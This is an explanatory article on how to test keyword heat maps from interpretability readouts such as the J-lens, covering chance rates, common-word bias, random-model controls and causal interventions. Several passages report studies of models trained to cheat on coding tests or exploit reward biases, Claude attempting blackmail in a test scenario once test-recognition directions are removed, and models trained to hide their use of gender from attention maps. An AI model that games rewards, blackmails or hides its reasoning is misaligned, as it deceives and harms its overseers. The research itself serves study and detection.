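The paper's main example is a feature in layer 1. With the logit lens, its top tokens included fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless". With Query Lens, they included "Everest", "summit", "GoPro" and "film", which fit the paper's description of the feature as travel documentary filmmaking. A "summit" row for this feature would be dark with the logit lens and bright with Query Lens. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it shows that the two methods can differ this much but not how often they do.

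Query Lens can also find the input tokens that would activate a feature most strongly. This matters for labels, because the words that activate a feature may differ from the words it promotes. But Query Lens explains single features, while a keyword heat map is usually computed from the whole state at a position. The J-lens already includes the effects of later layers, so Query Lens mainly shows what a logit-lens grid can miss.

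*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) interprets whole states, but in models that process images. These models divide a picture into small patches and convert each patch into a vector, which the language model treats like a token. The researchers compared each vector with a large collection of states that the same language model had produced while processing image captions. They described the vector using the words at the positions of the five most similar states.

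This approach differs from the logit lens in two ways that affect dark cells. It compares a state with other internal states, so the state does not have to resemble the model's final output. It also uses the sentence around each match, so it can join the pieces "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry". In one picture that contained text, this approach read a patch as "couch", the word printed there, while the logit lens gave "potato", a word that could plausibly come next. The "couch" cell for that patch would have been bright with this approach but could have been dark with the logit lens, although both used the same vector.

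Krojer and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five words fitted the marked part of the picture or something else in it. Across 15 models, at least one word fitted for 68% of patches with LatentLens, 32% when the patches were compared with the model's input word vectors, and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's judgments matched people's fairly well on 1,020 examples, scoring 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

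Part of this gap may come from the comparison texts, because words from image captions are more likely to fit a picture by luck than the fragments and punctuation marks in a model's vocabulary. The size of the collection mattered less. With 1% of the stored states, the method produced fitting words for 67% of patches in three of the models, compared with 72% for the full collection. Krojer and colleagues did not test the method on ordinary text or study whether the words it found affected the model's behaviour.

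When two readouts disagree, the brighter one is not necessarily right. Gurnee and colleagues describe a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning and received an answer in Russian. They examined the case with a natural-language autoencoder, which trains one model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Its descriptions suggested that Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early positions. However, the auditing agent that used the J-lens saw only the top 25 words at a single layer, so it could have missed a weaker signal or one in another layer. The autoencoder's descriptions can also include details that are not in the vector. The team used the autoencoder's findings as the correct answers for this test, so the result cannot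 show which readout was wrong.

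## Could the pattern arise from chance, common words or the choice of examples?

A heat map can have bright cells even when the readout has nothing to do with the text. Suppose a researcher tracks 30 keywords over 200 positions, using GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The researcher reads ten layers and colours a cell if the keyword is in the top 25 in at least one of them. Suppose also that the rankings are random, so that a word is equally likely to have any rank, and that each rank is independent of the others. Three steps then give the expected number of bright cells:

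1. The chance that a keyword is in the top 25 in one layer is 25 / 50,257, or about 0.05%.
2. The chance that it is in the top 25 in at least one of ten layers is 1 − (1 − 25/50,257)¹⁰, or about 0.5%.
3. The grid has 30 × 200 = 6,000 cells, so about 30 of them light up.

About 19 of the 30 keywords would have at least one bright cell by chance, so a row called "deception" would more likely than not have one. The total number of bright cells also depends on the researcher's rules. It falls to about 3 if the researcher reads only one layer, and to about 12 with a top-10 rule over all ten layers.

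### Measuring the chance rate

Some words rank highly in almost any text and others almost never do, so the share of cells that are bright by chance differs from row to row. If a word is in the top 25 at 5% of positions whatever the text, about ten cells in a row of 200 will be bright even when the text has nothing to do with that word.

The ranks are not independent across layers either. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to rank words similarly. If all ten layers gave identical rankings, the expected number of bright cells would fall from 30 to 3, the same as for a single layer.

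Similar keywords don't change the number of bright cells expected by chance, but they make those cells clump together. Suppose the 30 keywords form six groups of five near-synonyms, and the words in each group always light up together. The grid would still have about 30 bright cells on average, but they would form about six vertical bars of five. Neighbouring positions share most of their context, so a false signal can also stretch along a row. Chance can therefore produce a solid block that looks like a real pattern.

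For these reasons, researchers have to measure the chance rate instead of calculating it. The simplest way is to draw the same grid for comparison words unrelated to the text, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their word-list experiment by counting control words that never appear in the prompt. The comparison words should be about as common as the keywords and split into as many tokens. If the keywords light up 90 cells and the comparison words light up 85, chance could account for most of the pattern, but it is a poor explanation if the comparison words light up only five.

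### Choosing keywords after seeing the readout

With random rankings, about 63% of the vocabulary, or 31,700 tokens, would enter the top 25 somewhere in the 200-token text. If 50 tokens in the vocabulary were related to deception, about 32 of them would appear. A researcher who scanned the readout for suspicious words and gave each one a row could fill a grid with chance results.

Gurnee and colleagues chose their 28 tokens for recognising a test partly because each appeared in the top 20 at some layer and position in six versions of the blackmail scenario. This was a sensible way to find directions to remove from the model. But a heat map of these tokens over the same six prompts would be weak evidence. Every row would contain a high-ranking cell because of how the tokens were chosen, so new prompts would make a fairer test.

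*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes a search that extended to new texts. The reviewer worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with many Chinese tokens. They noticed tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the J-lens readout after lines of poetry. They then searched other texts and found the same tokens in crossword clues, tweets and other ambiguous texts, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. The tokens also appeared fairly often in ordinary chats. The team suspects that ambiguous sentences explain this too, but has not yet checked.

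Running a statistical test for every cell causes a similar problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this mistake on purpose, using a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its vectors over each sentence. At every layer, they found the main directions in which these averages varied. In a grid of layers and directions, they coloured each cell where the direction correlated with the sentence's positive or negative label at the usual 5% significance threshold. Several cells were coloured, even though the model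 had not been trained.

At the same threshold, a grid of 6,000 cells would have about 300 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 6,000, or about 0.000008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the cells that pass. The researchers expect the weak correlations in their BERT grid to fail both.

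### Common words

GPT-2's last step adds an output bias to each token's score, which is the same whatever the text. A self-described beginner in the field, who tested the J-lens on GPT-2, compared this bias with how often each token occurred in a sample of 300,000 tokens. The correlation between the bias and the logarithm of the frequency was 0.656, so log frequency accounts for about 43% of the variation in the bias.

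The logit lens and the J-lens both include this step, so both favour common words. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token before and after subtracting the bias. At the earliest layer, the median rank fell from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. Much of the success before the subtraction probably came about because the next token is often a common one.

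An attempt to improve the J-lens showed more clearly that a readout can score well by producing the same common tokens for every text. The J-lens had scored below the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, but it scored above it at seven after the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J. Yet only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 texts, and they were fillers such as commas and spaces.

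In a keyword grid, this bias can make a common word such as "time" look more important than "glacier". One remedy is to subtract each word's average score over many unrelated texts, as in this invented example:

| Keyword | Score at this position | Average over unrelated texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| glacier | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

"Time" has the higher score, but only "glacier" is unusually high for this text.

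Subtracting the average doesn't help if some words' scores vary more than others'. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers this as a possible explanation for why English words appear in Claude's readouts of text in other languages. English tokens may have longer vectors in the unembedding matrix because they are more common, which would make their scores vary more, and a top-k rule selects the highest scores. If two words' scores follow normal distributions with an average of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a word needs a score of 4 to enter the top 25, the first word enters about 0.003% of the time and the second about 2.3%, or roughly 700 times as often. Dividing each word's difference by its own standard deviation would correct for this. The reviewer still thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that Claude represents concepts in English by default.

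### Two attempts to repeat the J-lens results

The GPT-2 test was mainly meant to check whether the J-lens works better than the logit lens, and the J-lens did worse. The invited review, however, reports that the core claims about the J-lens held up on Qwen. The two attempts differed in almost every way. In the table, parameters are the numbers a model learns during training.

| | GPT-2 test | Qwen replication |
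|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 124 million and 355 million parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| Texts used to calculate J | 30, then 150 | 25 |
| What the lens had to find | The next token, or tokens up to five places ahead | Mostly unstated intermediate words |
| Summary of the ranks | Median | Harmonic mean |
| Result for the J-lens | Worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of 23 in the larger one | Successful on some tasks, weak or unsuccessful on others |

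The first GPT-2 measurement largely agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens is a poor predictor of the next token. The second is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens is supposed to pick up words that the model may say later. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens gave the tokens one to five places ahead lower probabilities than the logit lens did, by 8 to 9 natural-log units, or a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000. But most tokens in ordinary text are not unspoken concepts such as "Mars" in the question about a planet's colour, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

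The small number of texts probably doesn't explain the failure. According to the review, the original study found that a J from ten texts works almost as well as one from 1,000. The treatment of the first few tokens made more difference. The Qwen team left out the first four because those tokens had unusually long vectors. On GPT-2, leaving out the first 16 tokens of each text improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. Even with 32 left out, the J-lens still lost at every layer.

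Harmonic means and medians of ranks are not comparable either. The harmonic mean is the number of ranks divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For ranks of 1, 100 and 1,000, it is about 3, whereas the median is 100. One excellent rank can therefore produce a good harmonic mean, just as one good layer can produce a bright cell under a best-rank rule.

The team reproduced the results on Qwen for prompts in several languages and prompts with typing errors. Scores on a word-association task were poor, but the team counted it as a success because related words ranked much higher than others and the task's dataset allowed only one correct answer. That may be fair, but meeting a standard chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence than meeting one chosen beforehand. Telling the model to think about a concept worked moderately well, and swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model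 reported.

Results were less clear for questions with an unstated step. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the unstated step is "France" and the answer is "Paris". For these questions, swapping the answer's direction changed the output more than swapping the direction for the unstated step. The reviewer suspects that pairs like "France" and "Paris" have related directions in Qwen. If so, a "France" row could light up partly because the model is about to output "Paris".

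The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. This failure matters because the row of intermediate sums in Claude is one of the most striking results in the original study.

The reviewer expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and wants more data on how often it does. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the top words at some positions and layers make no sense to them, and they have not systematically measured how common this is. Until someone does, a strange word in a readout is a reason to investigate further, but not a finding by itself.

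### Wording that usually goes with a concept

A row can light up because of a few words that often accompany a concept, even when the concept is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that researchers might label "reasoning". They ran open models on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary web text, and picked the 100 features that differed most between the two. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly, typically words such as "Wait" and "Let", and inserted a few of them into the ordinary text.

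Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, including those with small effects. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed large effects. The team tried several ways of inserting the tokens and judged each feature by its strongest effect, which makes it easier for a feature to pass by luck, though luck is a less plausible explanation for the large effects.

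For features that did not react to inserted tokens, the team asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It had up to ten rounds to write texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and to rephrase real reasoning so that the feature did not activate. One of the texts without reasoning is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that starts with "Okay, the biggest issue". The team tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

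That result depends on a strict definition of a genuine feature, which had to respond to reasoning, ignore text that merely sounds like reasoning, and still respond when the wording changed. A long search for exceptions will also find them for features that track reasoning imperfectly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

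They also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders may capture the accompanying words rather than the reasoning. Suppose a state contains a part of size 1 in the direction for "Wait". The reasoning varies from text to text, so it is spread over 100 other directions, with a size of about 0.1 in each. Both parts have a total length of 1. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from each size, and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero, leaves 0.8 for "Wait" and nothing for the reasoning. Real training is more complicated, and they present this mathematical model only as motivation for the experiments.

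A researcher with a "reasoning" row can run the same kind of check on two rewritten texts, one that keeps words such as "Wait" and "Let" but removes the reasoning, and one that keeps the reasoning but changes the words. If the row shows high values in the first text but not the second, it is tracking the words and its label is wrong.

### Models that have learned nothing

Another check is to run the whole analysis on a model with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. The highlighted areas could still look plausible when the classifier's weights were random.

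In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on the normal Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions with random weights. A language model then described what activated each feature, and the team tested each description by asking a language model to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

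In many settings, the descriptions did about as well for random models as for trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. When the team replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance. The test could therefore detect input with no structure, but it couldn't reliably show whether a model had been trained.

A likely reason is that a random model still receives different vectors for different tokens and passes on some of that difference. A feature may respond only to the token "winter", which makes "winter" an accurate label even though the model has learned nothing about the season. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. In a keyword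 grid, the cells where "winter" occurs in the text are therefore the least informative, whereas a bright cell at "froze" is much harder to explain by the token alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher calculates a score for the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the analysis on B random models:

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

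If three of 100 random models match or beat the trained one, p is 4 / 101, or about 0.04. The lowest possible p with 100 random models is about 0.01. With a Bonferroni correction, a grid of 6,000 cells would need 119,999 random models before any cell could pass at the 0.05 level. Testing one number chosen in advance, such as the total count of bright cells in five named rows, is much easier because 19 random models are enough to reach 0.05.

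In each of three experiments with probes, the researchers compared the trained model with 100 versions that had random weights. A probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but it was not significantly better at any layer than on the random models. A probe for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random models only at the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% after they passed through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

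A pattern can fail this test even when the information is present. A word such as "terrible" indicates a review's tone before the model processes it, and part of this signal survives random layers. The test measures how much the trained layers add, which is what matters if a researcher claims that the model worked something out.

For the logit lens or the J-lens, randomising all the model's weights would make the test too easy. A random unembedding matrix would make the readout's words arbitrary, so almost any trained model would look better than the randomised one. A harder test keeps the trained input vectors and unembedding matrix and randomises only the layers between them.

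The same paper lists a less demanding option: rotating the internal vectors at random. Rotation preserves their lengths and the angles between them but breaks their connection with particular words. If the researcher uses the same rotation for all layers and positions, similar states stay similar, so false signals clump together as they would in a real grid. The output bias, which favors common words, also remains. Counting bright cells after many rotations would therefore give a more realistic chance rate than the figure of 30.

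### Patterns that depend on the examples

A row's label can fit one set of texts and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from the website Quora. The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and its top sentences from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

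To test whether people see patterns in any set of sentences, two people looked for a pattern in sets of ten top sentences mixed with sets of ten random ones, without knowing which kind each set was. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's vectors, so clear patterns among the top examples do not show that a direction has a special role in the model. Across the four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

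The team's explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble each other. A heat map row labelled from one collection can have the same problem, so researchers should check the label on a different kind of text before using it.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports similar surprises in an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. On a broad range of texts, the head also connected the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. When the researchers varied the year, the head responded strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones, a limit they had not noticed in the examples.

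Another head seemed to pick out places that did not belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Choosing a city at random would have given about 20%, so chance cannot explain the result.

On real text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others contained places from a single region. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had added information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the odd-one-out explanation. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what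 the head does with places. A heat map based only on their 185 sentences would have made that part look like the head's whole purpose.

### Controls in the deception-word counts

A comparison can rule out several of these problems at once, as when Gurnee and colleagues counted deception words in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They used a fixed list of words, such as "fake", and 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other half showed a test that the code had to pass.

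The team ran the same count on four versions of the model:

| Version | Training | Deception words at the inserted "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Almost none |
| After reading about cheating | Invented documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks | Many |
| After learning to cheat | The same documents, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training | All of the above, then training for better behaviour | Fewer than before safety training, but still many |

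Chance and word frequency are unlikely explanations because the baseline was nearly empty. If "fake" ranked highly just because it was common, or because the list contained many words, it should have appeared in the baseline too. All four versions were also given the same prompts. No version produced the signal on prompts that were not about coding, so the training had not made deception words more likely everywhere.

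The fixed list kept the team from changing the rows to suit each prompt. But if they had chosen the words after seeing the cheating model's readouts, the counts would still favour that model, and a fair test would need new prompts. A second list of equally common words unrelated to deception would show whether the training had also raised the counts of other unusual words.

The second version already had a strong signal after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. The words could reflect an intention to deceive, or the model could have learned to associate coding requests with the topic of those documents. Comparing it with the baseline cannot separate these explanations, because the baseline was not trained on the documents. A better control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheating but attribute it to other systems.

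The same question arises with a second model, which other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" entered the top 25 on all three kinds of prompt, including unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in the baseline. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls this result very impressive, but warns that such training can make a model think about its narrow subject all the time. A bright "reward" cell above the multiplication question would therefore be evidence about the model's training, but not about how it multiplied.

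Changing the instruction can also serve as a control. Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of their sentence-copying experiment with 40 concepts, telling Claude either to think about the concept or not to. When Claude was told not to, words beginning with "fail" entered the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when it was told to think about the concept. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures for the instruction not to think about the concept were 17% and 30%. The words therefore depended on both the instruction and the training. The team suggests that Claude had noticed its failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledges that the instruction alone could have produced the words.

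## When does a heat map support a claim about cause?

Even when chance and common wording cannot explain a bright row, the model may not be using the concept. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A researcher could make three claims about a bright "spider" cell, and each needs its own test:

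| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Spider" is readable at this position | Compare its score with those of control words and control texts | The controls are just as bright |
| The model uses "spider" to find the answer | Replace "spider" with another animal inside the model | The answer stays the same |
| The model uses "spider" at this position | Make the same replacement here and at a similar position where the row is dark | Both replacements have the same effect |

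When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6". This is good evidence that the model uses "spider", but it doesn't show at which positions.

A J-lens heat map does not by itself support a claim about cause, even though researchers compute the lens from the effects of internal changes on the output. The matrix J is an average over many positions in other texts, and every column at a given layer uses the same J. Two positions with identical states therefore get identical colours, even if one strongly affects later positions and the other does not. Such differences are probably common, since *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* finds that a few critical positions have much more influence than the rest.

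### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument about attention years before the J-lens. Many papers shaded words by their attention weights and treated the darkest words as the reasons for a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used small recurrent networks that read a text word by word and had a single attention step.

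In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is removed. The weights usually agreed only weakly with these measures. They then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the trained network. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but very different weights gave almost the same prediction.

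This can happen because each vector in such a network contains information from the surrounding words. If attention moves from "waste" to a nearby word, the network may still pick up that the review is negative. Keyword heat maps have the same problem, because a column's state can contain information from many earlier tokens.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. They therefore trained the networks differently.

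| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace: shuffled weights | The order of the weights in a trained network | Predictions often changed little |
| Jain and Wallace: searched weights | The weights for one text at a time | Very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter: equal weights | Training, with every word given the same weight | Little loss on some datasets, more on others |
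| Wiegreffe and Pinter: rival network | Training, with a reward for the same predictions but different weights | The possible difference depended on the dataset |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter: transferred weights | The weights imposed on a simpler network that ignores context | The original weights worked better than the rival's |

The experiment with equal weights matters because if a network does just as well without learned attention, researchers cannot use that network to test whether learned attention explains anything. The transfer experiment suggests that the original weights contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what people mean by an explanation, and that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as one.

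People still disagree about what counts as an explanation, but later experiments showed that attention weights can be an unreliable guide to which words influence a model's output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights and found that their size predicted the effect on the output only roughly. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put very little attention on words such as gendered pronouns while still relying on them. The resulting attention maps misled people into thinking that a biased model did not use gender. A word that gets little attention can therefore still influence a decision, and a researcher has to intervene to find out whether it does.

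### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues ran interventions of this kind with the J-lens. They asked Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. In one trial, Claude was about to answer "Soccer". The team swapped the J-lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in Claude's internal state, and it answered "Rugby". In the full experiment, they chose replacements that were not already among Claude's ten most likely answers.

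The researchers also tested whether any representation of the concept would work just as well. They split the vector for each concept into the small part that J-lens words can express and the remainder. All the changes had the same size.

| What the team swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
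| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-lens directions. When the team held the relevant J-lens amounts at their normal values, so that later layers could not rebuild the new word there, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

These results are partly built into the method, because a J-lens direction for "Rugby" is by definition one that tends to make the model say "Rugby". Questions with an unstated step provide better evidence, because the swapped word and the expected answer differ. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated word produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

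The "spider" direction might still contain a little of "8", so the swap could be changing the answer directly. To check this, the team compared swaps of the unstated word with swaps of the answer. Swapping the unstated word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used that word before computing the answer.

An experiment with (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 makes a direct effect even less likely. When the team replaced the intermediate result 42 with 63, the probability of 70 rose sharply, as it should if the model then adds 7. When they replaced 21 with 63 as well, in a separate swap, the probability of 133 rose instead, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the "63" direction pushed the model directly towards one answer, both swaps should have raised the probability of that answer.

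In the same calculation, "seventeen" appeared among the words in the model's state, but swapping the directions for 17 or 4 had almost no effect on the answer. The model had to use both numbers somehow, but apparently not in the form that the J-lens reads. A bright row for "seventeen" in a heat map would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model did the first addition.

Gurnee and colleagues found that, on questions with an unstated step, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. Swapping directions worked with all three lenses, though substantially more often with the J-lens. These gaps are smaller than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests when it describes J-lens directions as useful for interventions and says that this use is "largely absent" for the other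 two lenses.

### Removing the words for recognising a test

In the blackmail scenario, the team removed the directions of their 28 tokens for recognising a test, such as "fake". They ran each of six prompts 30 times with these directions removed and 30 times without any change.

| Outcome | No change | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

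If the removal had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the second group about once in 10,000 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the report of this experiment includes no control that removes 28 unrelated directions, which would show whether any change of this size can lead to blackmail.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises another possibility, that removing these directions simply stops Claude from writing words such as "test" in its reasoning, which affects what it does next. The reviewer still expects some real effect, because the unchanged model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the rate in those runs were 7%, as it was after the removal, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no attempts. But those runs may differ from the rest in other ways, such as coming mostly from the same prompts.

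Another experiment in the original study has a better control. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections, which lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 when it had to report on a faked software bug. Removing 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the removal did not make models dishonest in general. On a second set of tasks, the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so about half of the trained model's increase could be a general effect of the removal.

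### Why this evidence supports rows but not columns

The word swaps and the removal of test-related words both acted at every position. They support the claim that the words in the rows can affect the model's behaviour, but they don't show which positions matter. If a row for "fake" is bright at 40 positions, the whole effect could come from one of them, or from a position where the row is dark but not completely empty.

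When an intervention covers only part of the text, a negative result doesn't rule out an effect from the rest. In the experiment with Spanish passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" and "French" only at the question's tokens. Claude still continued the passage in Spanish, but it could have been using "Spanish" at the passage's tokens. In the test with line lengths, they swapped numbers at every position, and the line breaks did not move. But the readout contained almost no numbers during that task, so there was little to swap.

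Across different concepts, brighter words tend to have larger effects. In one experiment, researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in sentences such as "The capital of France is". The swap produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. Swaps were more likely to succeed if the model's state had pointed more strongly towards the original word beforehand. However, this experiment compared rows, and a similar relationship need not hold between the columns of one row.

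*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports that an intervention can shift the J-lens readout without changing the model's answer. The researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention block with the output from a text in another language. The readout shifted towards the other language, but the model switched to the answer implied by that language in only 1 of 80 pairs. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer and positions changed the answer in 29 pairs. Across individual trials, the shift in the readout correlated with the effect on behaviour at 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08 for the three components tested. The readout therefore contained some information about behaviour, but the size of its change was a poor measure of influence.

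A heat map that merges layers can hide differences in how those layers affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name either the concept or something else. Removing "France" from the later layers made Claude less likely to say it in both cases. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected naming, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked to name something else. Removing another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. A heat map of the best rank over all layers would combine the earlier and later layers in a single cell, so it couldn't show this difference.

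### A test that compares bright and dark positions

To support a claim about the columns, a researcher has to change some positions and leave the others alone. For the "spider" row, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose the keyword, the texts and the measure of the outcome before looking at any effects.
2. In each text, pick a few bright positions and an equal number of dark ones. Match them by type of token, distance from the answer and length of the internal vector.
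3. Push the state away from "spider" and towards "ant" by the same amount at the bright positions, and measure the change in the answer.
4. Make the same change at the dark positions instead.
5. Repeat both steps with random directions of the same size.
6. Compare the results across many texts, and count each text once rather than each cell.

With invented numbers, the fall in the probability of "8" might be:

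| Positions changed | From "spider" to "ant" | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 30 points | 4 points |
| Dark | 6 points | 3 points |

The change specific to "spider" is 26 points at the bright positions and 3 at the dark ones. This 23-point difference supports the heat map's pattern of bright and dark columns. If the swap had also caused a 30-point fall at the dark positions, it would still show that the model can use "spider", but the bright cells would not show where the model uses it.

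It is important to change both positions by the same amount. If the state extends 5 units towards "spider" at a bright position and 0.5 at a dark one, an ordinary swap changes the bright position ten times as much, so it would almost certainly have a larger effect there. But a fixed change can push a dark position into a state that the model would never reach by itself, so researchers should report both kinds of swap.

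Later layers may use "spider" at the same position, or attention may carry it to a later position. A researcher can tell these apart by blocking attention from later positions to the bright one and repeating the test. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that attention does carry concepts to later positions. When they inserted a concept into the user's message, Claude later reported it in 54% of trials. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-lens words reduced this to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

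Changing one position may have no effect even if the model uses the information there, because other positions may hold copies. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an experiment that weakened tokens meaning "what does it mean" in Qwen, usually at punctuation marks and the formatting tokens after the user's message. The model then recognised puns and poems less often, but weakening the tokens at any single position did not have this effect. The test should therefore also change all the bright positions together.

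In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found two more reasons why an intervention can fail. They studied Ouro, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. Each pass tended to rebuild the original content, so they had to maintain a change through every remaining pass. In another test, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did. If one small change has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

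Wang, Liu and colleagues came closer to testing columns when they changed the direction for "dog" at one position at a time. Their experiment shows that position-specific tests are practical, but to test a keyword heat map, researchers also have to choose the positions by their brightness.

### Causal tracing

Other heat maps show the effects of interventions directly. A well-known method is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works in three steps:

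1. Run the model normally, save its internal states and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the run with noise, but restore the saved state at one layer and position. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the value of that cell.

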